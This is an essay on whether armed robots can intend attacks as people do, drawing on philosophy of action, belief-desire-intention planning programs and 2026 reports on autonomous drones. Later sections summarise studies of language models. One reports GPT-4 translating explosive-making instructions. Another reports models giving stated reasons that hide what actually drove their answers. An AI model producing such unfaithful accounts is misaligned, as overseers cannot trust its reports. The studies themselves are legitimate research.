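# Whether a robot can intend an attack in the same sense as a person

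## What does it mean to say that a person or a robot intends to attack?

An intention is a commitment to doing something, and it guides a person's planning and action until they carry it out or drop it. Judges, police officers and historians routinely ascribe intentions to people, and an intention to attack is among the most serious. People now also say that an armed robot "plans" an ambush, "wants" to reach a target or "intends" to fire. Philosophers disagree about whether such statements can be literally true or are only useful figures of speech. Much of the argument on both sides draws on twentieth-century work about human action, which was written without robots in mind.

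Suppose an army sends out a tracked robot with a machine gun and tells it to stop supply trucks on a valley road. The robot picks a ridge above the road and waits for dusk before it climbs. Halfway up, it finds the track blocked by a rockfall, changes its route and reaches the ridge from the far side. When the first truck rounds the bend, it fires. Someone watching could easily describe this in terms of purposes, saying that the robot was waiting for cover, then getting round the rockfall, then attacking. The robot is an embodied system, meaning that it senses and changes the physical world through a body of its own. Its behaviour also looks goal-directed, meaning that it seems to act to bring about a certain outcome and to adjust when circumstances change.

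The watcher cannot see what produces the behaviour, though, and machines of very different kinds could produce it.

### Three versions of the robot

Version A fires whenever a sensor matches a stored pattern, such as the heat and outline of a truck. Its crew did most of the planning. They chose the ridge, loaded the route, and fitted a light sensor that releases the brakes at dusk. They also wrote a rule that makes the vehicle back up and try the next track on a list whenever its bumper hits something solid. Each response has its own trigger, and no part of A represents the attack as a whole or what the road will be like in an hour.

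Some real weapons resemble A, including some old ones. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, and even a device with no computing in it can meet that description. In Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026), the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde applies the term to the anti-personnel mine, since it explodes when someone steps on it. A much more complex weapon killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which retells a *New York Times* investigation, Russian operators directed a drone towards a particular gas station, and its software selected the target over the last stretch of the flight. The developers had reportedly trained the system to recognise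 propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building near the station and blew up there. Recognising a propane tank takes far more processing than detecting the pressure of a foot, but the division of labour still looks like A's, because people chose the place and the kind of thing to hit, and a match triggered the attack.

Version B is a planner. It stores a map, a description of the required outcome (no truck gets past the bend) and a list of actions it can perform, each with the conditions it requires and the changes it produces. Driving to the ridge requires an open track and leaves the robot on the ridge; firing requires a clear line of sight. In the simplest form of the problem, the robot starts in a situation *s* and a program searches for a sequence of actions *a*₁, *a*₂, … *a*ₙ that leads from *s* to a situation that fits the description. With ten possible actions at each step,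 there are already a million six-step sequences, so the program discards unpromising ones early and ranks the rest by risk and the resources they require. A climb at dusk ranks above one in daylight, which the program scores as likely to end in the robot's destruction. B stores the winning sequence and works through it. If the camera shows a rockfall that makes a remaining step impossible, B corrects the map and searches again from its current position.

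Version C is a large neural network that engineers trained on images, text and recordings of movement. It takes camera pictures and an order in ordinary language, and produces a written plan and a stream of commands to the motors and the gun. The plan might read, "Move to the ridge east of the bridge after dark, keep below the skyline, engage the lead vehicle." Nobody wrote the list of actions or the rule about dusk. C's engineers can read its plan more easily than B's search, but they are less sure what the plan does. The words may control the movements, or the network may produce both from something else inside it that nobody has interpreted.

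### Armed robots in 2026

In the wars of 2026 people still make most of the decisions that the imagined robot makes for itself. Noone (2026), in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line*, reports that Ukrainian forces killed five Russian soldiers north of Dobropillya with no infantry nearby, but human operators controlled all three aerial drones and both ground vehicles, which carried heavy machine guns. The operators depend on a satellite link. Enemy jamming gives Ukraine a reason to want ground robots that need no link, but even the latest machine vision copes badly with churned-up terrain. In November Ukraine sent 28 armed ground robots at Russian lines with no soldiers among them, and Russian drones defeated them, according to Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*. Full autonomy has gone further in the air. Small Wars Journal's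 *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a still unconfirmed test near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024, in which Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers with no human oversight. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) cites the head of a Ukrainian drone company, who called it a one-off test in which the drones flew to the front and then switched to a mode for detecting and attacking any target in a set area. It also cites a Ukrainian commander who says that his own pilots use only semi-autonomous systems and that people always make the key decisions. Humanoid robots are well behind both ground robots and drones. Baptista (2026), in *From dance floor to war*, found no evidence that China has placed an armed humanoid with an operational unit, although a Chinese military newspaper has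 discussed how a robot might get authority to fire on a living target that a human has verified. Two American Phantom humanoids have reportedly undergone tests in Ukraine, according to Parakilas (2026), in *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?*. Their maker says that its robots have moved heavy objects there, but Tangermann (2026), in *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying*, thinks the model does not look ready to hold a gun. None of these reports describes a ground robot that could take a one-line order about a valley road and carry it out without further human help.

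### What a person has who intends to attack

Suppose the army gives the order to a soldier instead. By noon she has decided to attack, but she is still lying under a tree a mile from the road, doing nothing. She already intends to attack, so her intention cannot be the attack itself, which has not begun. It is also more than a wish. She may wish for rain, but she cannot intend it, because rain is not something she can do. An intention also differs from a prediction of one's own conduct. A nervous recruit might expect, from past experience, to panic and open fire too early without intending to.

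Philosophers distinguish an intention to do something in the future, like the soldier's at noon, from the intention with which someone is acting, like the soldier's as she aims. Three accounts have shaped most later discussion, and they differ in which kind of intention they explain first.

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe started from the action in progress. In *Intention* (1957) she proposed that intentional actions are those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. If the soldier at dusk is repeatedly asked why, she can answer that she is lying on the ridge to cover the road, covering the road to stop the trucks, and stopping the trucks to cut off the garrison at the end of the valley. Each answer gives a wider description of what she is doing. If she had jumped at a noise, she could also say why ("The shell startled me"), but she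 would be giving only a cause. If she says "I had no idea I was doing that", the question does not apply, and her reply shows that her action was not intentional under that description. If she says "No particular reason", the question still applies, and her answer is that she had no reason.

This makes intention relative to how an action is described. Anscombe's example is a man who pumps poisoned water into the tank of a house. He moves his arm up and down, works the pump, refills the tank and poisons the people inside, and these are four descriptions of one action. He also casts a moving shadow on the rock behind him, but the question "Why are you casting a shadow?" doesn't apply unless he has some purpose in doing so. The soldier likewise presses a trigger, fires a rifle, stops a truck, wears the barrel a little and frightens some crows. These all describe one action, which she intends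 under only some of the descriptions.

Anscombe added the condition that the soldier must know she is aiming at the truck without watching herself to find out. A spotter beside her has to look. Anscombe illustrated the difference with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he puts in the basket. Suppose both papers say "butter" but the man takes margarine. The detective should correct his notes, but the shopper's mistake is in what he bought, and changing the list would not fix it. The soldier's knowledge of what she is doing resembles the shopping list because it is knowledge of something she is bringing about. If her conduct doesn't match it, the mistake is in the conduct.

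The American philosopher Donald Davidson accepted much of this but thought it left something out. A person can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose the soldier has orders to stop the trucks and also hates the man driving the first one. Both are reasons to fire, but she might fire only because of the orders. An onlooker who knew both reasons would not yet know why she fired. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Davidson argued that the reason she acted on differs from the reason she merely had because it caused her action. On his account, a person acts for a reason when a favourable attitude towards some kind of action and a belief that this action is of that kind together cause the action. Favourable attitudes include wants, urges and moral convictions. The soldier wants to stop the trucks and believes that firing will stop them, and together the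 want and the belief cause her to fire.

A want and a belief must cause a movement in the right way for the movement to be intentional. Davidson showed why in "Freedom to Act" (1973) with the example of a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The want and the belief so unnerve him that his hands go slack, and the other man falls. They caused the very movement that would give him what he wanted, yet he did not let go intentionally. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out which causal routes are the right ones. Later writers have mostly looked for the answer in guidance. In a normal action, the person's state goes on controlling the movement and would correct it if it went astray, whereas the climber's nerves deliver one jolt and control nothing afterwards. That seems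 a reasonable first approximation, and it has the advantage that one can check for guidance.

Davidson at first thought that a belief and a desire were enough for intention, and that "intention" named no further state. The soldier under the tree is a problem for that view because she intends something while doing nothing. In "Intending" (1978), he changed his mind and argued that an intention is an all-out judgement that the action is the thing to do, whereas a desire presents the action as good in some respect, even if it may be bad in others. Weakness of will is a problem for this later view, because a soldier can sincerely judge that on balance she ought to hold her fire and still intend to shoot.

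Michael Bratman, who wrote his doctorate under Davidson, started from cases like that of the soldier under the tree. His *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats intentions as the parts of plans. People have limited time to think and need to coordinate with others and with their own later actions, so they settle some matters in advance and leave the rest open. The soldier decides at noon to attack from the ridge at dusk, but leaves open which truck to fire at and how to get away. This partial plan changes how she thinks during the afternoon.

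A soldier who intends to attack a convoy stops deliberating about whether to attack. She could reopen the question, and she should if she learns that the convoy is carrying prisoners, but without such news she treats it as closed. She also stops seriously considering options that conflict with the attack. If her sergeant asks for a volunteer to guard the bridge that evening, she need not consider volunteering, since she cannot be in both places. She still has to work out how to carry out the attack, including how to get up to her position and how much ammunition to carry, and she has to do so in time. Philosophers call working out the steps to a goal one has already settled on means-end reasoning.

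Desires have none of these effects. The soldier can rationally want both to be on the ridge at dusk and to be asleep in bed at dusk, but she can't rationally intend both if she knows she can't do both. Or suppose two ridges are equally high and equally well covered, and neither her desires nor her judgement of what is best favours one over the other. She settles on the northern one anyway, and from then on she studies the northern path and ignores the southern one. Her choice has added something to her desires and judgement, which Bratman calls commitment.

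He also used the idea to separate what an attacker intends from what she merely foresees, with a pair of cases that has become standard. Two bomber pilots each expect to kill the children in a certain school. The Terror Bomber means to kill them to break the enemy's morale. The Strategic Bomber means to destroy a munitions plant next to the school and knows that the blast will reach the children. The Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, for instance by finding out when they are in class. He will also turn down an otherwise useful troop movement if it would lead the enemy to evacuate them. The Strategic Bomber doesn't have to work out how to kill them, and he has no such reason to refuse the troop movement, because his plan would go ahead just as well if the children left.

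The same test works in the valley. Suppose the driver jumps clear and runs, and the truck rolls into a ditch. If the soldier intended only to stop the truck, she is done, but if she intended to kill the driver, she will aim at him as he runs. An engineer could set up the same situation for version B or version C and see what the gun does, but what the result would prove about intention depends on what else intending requires.

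### Six marks of intention

Put side by side, the three accounts give a list of things to look for in the soldier, and afterwards in the robot.

1. Content: the state represents something for its owner to do, such as stopping this truck on this road.
2. Reasons: the state arises from what its owner wants and believes, so that "Why?" has an answer that gives a reason and more than a cause.
3. Guidance: the state brings the action about in the right way and goes on correcting it while it lasts.
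4. Commitment: the state settles the matter, and its owner does not reopen it without new grounds.
5. Planning: the state prompts its owner to reason about means and to set aside incompatible options.
6. Self-knowledge: its owner knows what she is doing without having to observe herself.

None of the three philosophers would accept every mark on the list. Anscombe thought it a mistake to picture an intention as an inner state that pushes the body into motion, so she would object to the wording of the third mark and perhaps to the word "state" throughout. Davidson doubted the sixth mark. He imagined a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies at once and has no idea whether the tenth is legible. Davidson held that if it is, the man is making ten copies intentionally without knowing that he is. Anscombe's defenders reply that he does know what he is doing under a more modest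 description, such as pressing hard in order to make copies, and the dispute continues. Commitment and planning fit the soldier at noon much better than they fit a soldier who meets a truck by surprise and fires at once, yet the second soldier also fires intentionally, with almost no plan. It is therefore better to treat the marks as evidence to be weighed together than as a definition, and to ask of any mark that a machine lacks whether a person could lack it and still intend.

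### Intention and intentionality

The first mark, content, raises a difficulty that the other five do not, and it is easy to miss because *intention* and *intentionality* sound alike. Philosophers use *intentionality* to mean being about something. A belief about the weather has it, and so do a fear of dogs and a memory of a street. Franz Brentano, a nineteenth-century German philosopher, took the term from medieval logic and proposed that intentionality distinguishes minds from everything else. Intentions have intentionality too, since an intention to stop a truck is about the truck and about stopping it. But most mental states that have intentionality are not intentions. The soldier's belief that the road is wet, for example, is about the road but does not commit her to doing anything.

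Philosophers distinguish three ways in which a thing can be about something or seem to be. A state has original intentionality if it is about something in its own right, without depending on an interpreter or maker. A belief like the soldier's about the road is the standard example. A thing has derived intentionality if its aboutness comes from someone else's mind. The word "truck" on a sheet of paper, for example, would mean nothing if nobody had ever read or written English. As-if intentionality is only the appearance of aboutness, as when people say that water "wants" to run downhill. The term comes from the American philosopher John Searle, who in 2014 denied that machines have any motives.

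B's stored plan includes a symbol that the engineers have labelled TRUCK. If they had labelled it X17, the search would have run in the same way and the robot would have climbed the same ridge, so the label contributes nothing to B's behaviour. The symbol may still stand for trucks because of its links to the camera and the gun. Or it may stand for trucks only as a pin on a general's map does, because people have decided to read it that way. On the second view, B could have a state that guides its movements, survives interruptions and prompts further search, but the state would not be an intention to stop a truck, because it would be about trucks only under the engineers' interpretation. Some philosophers reject this contrast between original aboutness and aboutness derived from people's interpretation. One of them, Daniel Dennett, held that a system has beliefs and desires if people can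 reliably predict it by treating it as a rational agent, which he called taking the intentional stance. For anyone who accepts the contrast, it is the main obstacle to saying that a robot that plans well literally has intentions.

### What "in the same sense" can mean

Someone who asks whether a robot can intend an attack in the same sense as a person may be asking any of three questions.

One question is whether "intends" means the same in "The robot intends to attack" as in "The soldier intends to attack". If it does, the sentence about the robot is a literal attribution, which is a statement that a system intends something, meant and assessed as true or false in the ordinary sense of the word. Many words change meaning when applied to a new subject. A healthy diet keeps people well, which is a different but related meaning from the one in "a healthy child", and a sea described as angry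 does not feel anger. Linguists sometimes test for such a change by using one verb for two subjects. "The child is angry and so is the sea" sounds like a joke, but "The soldier intends to attack at dusk, and so does the robot" does not, at least to many people. Even if "intends" has its ordinary meaning in that sentence, what it says about the robot may be false.

Another question is whether the inner state that makes the sentence true of the soldier is the same kind of thing as whatever makes it true of the robot, if anything does. Using the same word for both does not guarantee that they are. People called two different minerals "jade" for centuries before a chemist found in 1863 that jadeite and nephrite have different compositions, and jewellers still use one word for both. The answer also depends on how one sorts states into kinds. A state's functional role is what causes it, what it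 causes and how it interacts with other states. Someone who sorts by functional role will compare B's stored plan with the soldier's resolve, mark by mark. For someone who sorts by what a state is made of, how it came to have its content or whether being in it feels like anything, that comparison may do little to answer the question.

The remaining question is moral and legal. Does saying that a robot intends to attack have the same consequences as saying it of a soldier, so that one could blame the robot, punish it, or find it guilty of a crime that requires intent? People already treat this question separately from the other two. A seven-year-old in England who throws a stone at a window may intend to break it, in the ordinary meaning of the word and presumably with the same kind of state of mind as an adult, but no court there can convict a child under ten. Courts do find that companies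 intended to defraud their customers, and fine them for it, though hardly anyone supposes that a company has a state of mind over and above those of the people who run it.

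## Can a robot's plans do the work that intentions do in a person?

Bratman's account of plans became a design for computer programs within about a year of his book. In "Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning" (1988), he, David Israel and Martha Pollack started from the problem that the world keeps changing while a machine, like a person, decides what to do. A machine that reopened every question at every moment would never act. They proposed that it should store plans, many of them only partly worked out, and use them to limit what it considers next.

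### One cycle of a belief-desire-intention program

Programmers call systems of this type belief-desire-intention programs. The "beliefs" are a database of facts about the world, the "desires" are a list of outcomes to aim for, and the "intentions" are the plans the program has adopted. Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky built an early one in the 1980s and ran it on a mobile robot. Suppose the engineers write version B's control program this way. When B meets the rockfall, one cycle goes as follows.

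1. The program updates its beliefs. The camera shows rocks across the north track, so "north track open" becomes "north track blocked".
2. It lists options. Its library of plans contains two other routes to the ridge, and a radio message has just asked for a vehicle to watch a ford five miles away at dusk.
3. It filters the options against the plans it has already adopted. B can't be at the ford and on the ridge at dusk, so the program discards the ford without calculating what going there would be worth. An override lets a few kinds of message through, such as a report that the trucks are carrying prisoners.
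4. It compares the remaining options and adopts the route round the far side.
5. It works out the next stretch of that route and leaves later matters open, such as which truck to fire at.
6. It carries out one step, then deletes any plan that it has completed, can no longer complete or no longer has a use for.

B could manage the climb with search alone. This design adds the filter, which does for B what the soldier's decision did for her when the sergeant wanted a volunteer for the bridge. Engineers can also set how readily the program reconsiders. David Kinny and Georgeff compared settings in 1991, in a simulated world where targets appeared and vanished. Programs that finished a plan before reconsidering scored better when the world changed slowly, while programs that frequently reconsidered scored better when it changed fast. Commitment helped in the simulation for the reason Bratman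 gave for people.

The word "intention" in the code is no better as evidence than the label TRUCK on B's map. The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained in 1976 that his colleagues gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and then took the names as proof of what the programs did. But B would still discard the ford if its engineers called the list of adopted plans something else.

### Intention as a persistent goal

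Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque tried to state exactly what such a program would have to do. In "Intention Is Choice with Commitment" (1990), they built intention out of belief, goals and time, beginning with what they called a persistent goal:

P-GOAL(*x*, *p*) = BEL(*x*, ¬*p*) ∧ GOAL(*x*, LATER *p*) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(*x*, *p*) ∨ BEL(*x*, □¬*p*), ¬GOAL(*x*, LATER *p*))

Here *x* is the agent and *p* is a state of the world, such as the trucks having stopped. BEL(*x*, *p*) means that *x* believes *p*, and GOAL(*x*, *p*) means that *p* holds in every future that *x* has chosen to pursue. The sign ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and □ means "always from now on". LATER *p* means that *p* is false now but will be true later. BEFORE(*q*, *r*) means that *r* does not become true until *q* has. In words, *x* believes that *p* is not yet true, has chosen to pursue only futures in which *p*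 becomes true, and will not give up that choice until *x* believes either that *p* is true or that *p* never will be.

At noon B's database doesn't list the trucks as stopped, and B accepts only plans that end with the trucks stopped. The rockfall removes one route but leaves the goal in place. Whether B satisfies the last part of the definition depends on code that nobody watching the robot can see. If the engineers included a timer that clears the goal after three hours, B will drop the goal even if its database still shows that the trucks can be stopped, so B never had a persistent goal. Cohen and Levesque also offered a less strict version, which most soldiers' intentions resemble. In this version, the agent may also drop the goal if it stops believing some further condition, such as that its commander still wants the trucks stopped.

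For an intention to perform an action *a*, they wrote:

INTEND(*x*, *a*) = P-GOAL(*x*, DONE(*x*, [BEL(*x*, HAPPENS *a*)?; *a*]))

HAPPENS *a* means that *a* is about to happen, and DONE means that *x* has just done what is in the square brackets. The question mark turns a statement into a check that it is true at that moment, and the semicolon means "and then". So B intends to fire if it has the persistent goal of having fired immediately after believing it was about to. The check excludes accidents. If a jolt sets off the gun and the bullet happens to stop a truck, B has not carried out its intention. Davidson's climber is harder to exclude, since he might feel his grip loosening and believe, correctly, that he is about to let go.

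Side effects cause more trouble. Suppose the engineers give B an explosive charge to destroy the bridge that the trucks have to cross, and any blast there raises dust. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, an agent can choose only futures that it believes possible. If B permanently believes that blasts raise dust, every future it can choose in which it destroys the bridge also contains dust, so the dust counts as a goal too. Cohen and Levesque replied that an agent could stop believing in such a connection and then drop the side effect as a goal while still pursuing the main one. But if the engineers have fixed the rule in B's database, B never stops believing it. Whenever the attack succeeds, B has therefore kept both the dust and the bridge's destruction as goals until it believed each had happened.

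### Telling ends and means from side effects

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, distinguish intended outcomes, like the bridge, from side effects, like the dust, by asking what the agent would do if an outcome were guaranteed. An agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would become at least as good for the agent once it also produced that outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would have no reason to start the fire if the money were coming anyway, but he would still want to start it if the car were certain to burn anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

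Suppose B's program assigns a value of 100 to stopping the trucks. It subtracts 10 for the explosives used and 5 for the dust, which gives away B's position, so setting off the charge is worth 100 − 10 − 5 = 85. The alternative, staying hidden, is worth 0 because the trucks get through. B intends an outcome if guaranteeing it would raise the value of staying hidden to 85 or more.

| Guaranteed in advance | Value of staying hidden | Does B intend it? |
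|---|---|---|
| Trucks stopped | 100 | Yes, as the end |
| Bridge destroyed | 100 | Yes, as the means |
| Dust cloud | −5 | No |

Ward and colleagues also count only the smallest set of outcomes that passes the test. Without this condition, the dust would count merely because it was grouped with the bridge. If someone guaranteed both, staying hidden would be worth 95, which also exceeds 85. The bridge passes alone, so the dust is excluded.

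The answer changes if the engineers change what B values. Suppose the dust hides friendly infantry, so they value it at +50. Setting off the charge is now worth 140. Staying hidden would be worth 100 if the trucks were guaranteed to stop, 50 if the dust were guaranteed, and 150 if both were. Only guaranteeing both makes staying hidden the better choice, so B now intends both, although the explosion and the dust have not changed. Bratman's two bombers differed in the same way, since the same deaths were a means for one and a side effect for the other.

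Engineers often don't know what a machine values, so Ward and colleagues add a version of the test that relies only on behaviour. An experimenter fixes the outcome and sees whether the machine changes what it does. They prove that the two versions agree if the machine does what is best for it whatever outcome the experimenter fixes, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. In one of their examples, other researchers had trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When those researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the program still ran to the far right, so it had not intended to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places did change course.

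Version A fails this test. If a truck has already broken down on the road with its engine hot, A's sensor still finds a match and A still fires, so A did not fire in order to stop the truck. B detects that the situation already matches its description of the required outcome, so it does not fire. But a float valve in a water tank also passes, since it stays shut if somebody has already filled the tank. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural test covers a very broad range of systems, and they think it best fits those that behave most like rational agents. The definition also covers only the intention with which an agent acts, so it leaves out the soldier who is still lying under her tree at noon.

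When they tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, some of the results were sensible. The model told a user who reported a heart attack and asked about aspirin to call for help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was coming, it recommended aspirin, which suggests that it had first answered as it did to get him help. GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, this strange result means that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that naming it changed how the model weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. Testing version C by adding "the trucks have already stopped" to its orders would have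 the same problem, because the extra words might change its behaviour for some other reason, so parking a few broken-down trucks on the road would be a better test.

### How a trained robot gets from an order to a movement

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a system that works much like version C, although its tasks are domestic. It consists of two neural networks. An orchestrator receives the user's request and the camera images, breaks the task into steps, and determines when the robot has finished one and should start the next. An action model receives each step as a sentence in ordinary language and turns it into movement. Google DeepMind trained the action model on recordings from three kinds of robot, one of them humanoid, and on text, images and video from the internet.

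If a robot is asked to pack a suitcase for London, the orchestrator can look up the traveller's itinerary and the weather forecast, choose suitable clothes, and send an instruction to pack the rain jacket. The action model divides this instruction into steps lasting a few seconds each, such as picking up the jacket from the wardrobe. It may then write itself even smaller instructions, such as moving the gripper to the left, before it sends commands to the motors. It adds what it writes to its own input, so the text can affect what it does next.

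This is recognisably means-end reasoning, and no engineer had to list the actions or their conditions as B's engineers did. Robots made considerably more progress on tasks with several steps when Google DeepMind switched on the action model's written notes. Google DeepMind's explanation is that the network can use its skill with language to get from "sort the clothes" to a short movement described in words, which leaves only a simple translation to make. The comparison shows that writing notes helps, but not that each movement follows from the note before it.

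### Looking for intentions inside a language model

Researchers can also look for intentions in a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, reviewed this work in *Intention-like representations in language models?* and explains his argument in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast interview *#26 Iwan Williams*. He looks for five properties. An intention directs behaviour instead of describing the world, can concern the distant future, can be abstract (such as an intention to get a well-paid job), involves commitment, and takes part in planning. He relies on Bratman for the last two.

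His first candidate comes from Todd, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. If a user gives a language model a few pairs of opposites and then the word "up", it usually answers "down". Todd and colleagues found that a small number of the network's components carry a compact code for the task, a list of numbers they call a function vector. When researchers insert the function vector for opposites while the model processes the word "common" with no examples, the model tends to produce "rare". The function vector therefore does something like what an intention does, because it represents a kind of task and causes the model to perform it.

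The other candidate comes from experiments by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Before Claude began the second line, its activations contained a representation of "rabbit". That representation affected both the last word and the words leading up to it, so the model was writing towards an ending.

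Williams calls the result "mixed" in the abstract on PhilPeople. He thinks the evidence for planning is fairly strong and the evidence for commitment is weakest. Representations of other possible endings, such as "habit", were active alongside "rabbit" and also affected the line. The model then picks its next word at random from weighted possibilities, so it might end the line differently on another run. An intention to attack from the northern ridge is supposed to rule out the southern one, whereas the model seems only to lean towards "rabbit". In the same interview, Williams doubts whether these representations all have the function of directing behaviour. Some may have arisen while the model was learning to predict existing text, which would make their effect on its own writing a by-product. That doubt is partly about where a machine's purposes come from, which is a separate question from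 what its states do.

### A language model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a task closer to the robot's than rhyming is. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, a text map and had it move one square at a time towards a goal. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floor to dense mazes. The model made the best available move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to the look of particular maps.

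In one variant, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Bratman's filter is supposed to rule out such detours. An armed robot with the same weakness might leave its route for something that resembled a target from its training.

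They then trained separate small networks, known as probes, to reconstruct the map from the model's activations, with about 70 to 75% accuracy. The reconstructed map was vague about the walls but usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. It helped to explain the model's mistakes, because on average 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the reconstructed one. Similarly, a soldier who walks towards the old site of a bridge that the enemy has moved is wrong about where the bridge is, but she is still trying to reach it. The model's behaviour alone could not have shown whether it was making this kind of error or moving aimlessly.

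Arghal and colleagues used another probe to look for plans. After the model had finished its written reasoning, the probe predicted the next move correctly 66.49% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, it was correct only 41.5% of the time, but it predicted long sequences better than it did afterward. It got the next five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases, against about 0.1% for guessing. So the model's activations carried some information about moves several steps ahead, though not much. Arghal and colleagues did not show that this information produced the moves. When they altered the activations to shift the goal or the model's position, its choices changed only if they altered every layer of the network at once, and only at certain points in the text. They regard the causal link as an open question, and whether the model meets the mark of guidance depends on the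 answer.

### Does the machine know what it is doing?

Anscombe's soldier can say what she is doing without watching herself. Version A can give no account of its actions. Version B could give one by the method of SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program from the early 1970s, which moved simulated blocks. SHRDLU answered questions about why it had moved a block by looking up the goal that the move served, then the goal above that, until it reached the user's request. B could trace firing back to stopping the trucks in the same way, which matches Anscombe's series of "Why?" questions surprisingly well. B's stored plan also resembles the shopper's list. If the plan specifies the far side of the ridge and the robot drives to the near side, the mistake is in the driving. But B can report only what its engineers arranged for it to record, and its ability to look up a record is weak evidence that it knows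 anything.

A trained model's reports about its inner states are hard to assess because it has read countless human descriptions of inner life and can imitate them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a way around this problem. Researchers planted a concept in the activations of several Claude models and asked whether the model noticed anything. To plant the concept of capital letters, for example, they used the difference between a model's activations on text in capitals and its activations on a comparison text. They counted a report as introspection only if it depended on the inner state through an internal route, rather than through the model reading its own output, which is close to Anscombe's condition. The two best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, noticed and named the planted concept about 20% of the time when the researchers chose the right layer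 and strength. In 100 trials without a planted concept, the standard models never reported one.

Another experiment bears more directly on intention. The researchers inserted the word "bread" into a conversation as if it were the model's answer, where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But when the researchers also planted the pattern for "bread" in the model's activations from before the answer, the model accepted the word as intended. It apparently used its earlier state to decide whether it had meant the word.

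Noticing a planted concept seems more like observing oneself, as Anscombe's detective observes the shopper, than like the shopper's knowledge of what he is buying. The "bread" experiment comes closer to the shopper's knowledge, but the match is imperfect because the planted pattern had not produced the word that the model went on to claim as its own. People make the same mistake. In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. In most trials the participants failed to notice, and many gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Nobody took this to show that people never make choices. The experiments on Claude support an unreliable form of self-knowledge, which may be enough for intention, since Davidson's man with the carbon copies seems to act intentionally without any.

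### Unstable plans and fragile probes

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), are confident that language models represent the world. They are much less sure that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, because these also require stable tendencies to act. They find the best evidence for these in programs that write software over many steps. Such a program often lists its tasks, works through them, tests the result and revises the list when something fails. But they also point out that users set its goals, that it often starts each session with no memory of the last, and that its training may have left it with competing tendencies. The lack of memory seems the least serious of these objections for an attack on a valley road, because a soldier with amnesia could still form an intention at noon and carry it out at dusk.

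They regard instability as potentially the most serious threat. A small change in the wording of a request can change what a language model does, which makes it hard to see a single goal behind its behaviour. The problem may extend to the inner codes that Williams discusses. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found that a concept's function vector for open questions is almost unrelated to its function vector for multiple-choice questions. They also found other codes that are more stable across formats.

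Goldstein and Levinstein sketch two replies. Each session might involve a separate agent with its own goal, such as winning at chess or writing a poem. Or a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might lie behind all the variation, with the model sometimes saying things it does not believe. The first reply suits version C quite well, because C's intention has to last only for one mission. But it would not help if C changed its goal on the way up the ridge because somebody rephrased a radio message. The second reply is riskier, since almost any inconsistency could be explained as a lie unless researchers can say in advance what behavior the hidden goal would produce.

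Another objection is that C's written plan may have little to do with its actions. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models can give step-by-step explanations that leave out what influenced their answers. They arranged sample questions so that the right answer was always (A), and models began to favour (A) but gave other reasons for their choices. In a system like Google DeepMind's, part of the plan must affect the robot's actions, because the action model receives the orchestrator's sentences as instructions. But the reasons the orchestrator writes down for choosing those sentences might not be what led it to choose them. Engineers could test whether the plan guides the robot by changing it partway through, from the east side of the bridge to the west, and watching where the robot went. If it kept going east, the text would at best describe the robot's actions without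 guiding them.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that researchers who look inside models are working at the wrong level. A probe finds what its designers train it to find. In studies of a model that plays the board game Othello, for example, the results depended heavily on whether researchers described the squares as black and white or as "mine" and "yours". Probes also can't easily tell a belief from an assumption made only for practical purposes. To tell them apart in a person, we would change the stakes or the evidence and see what she does. Friedman and Duede want researchers to test models in the same way, across different prompts, tools and conversation histories.

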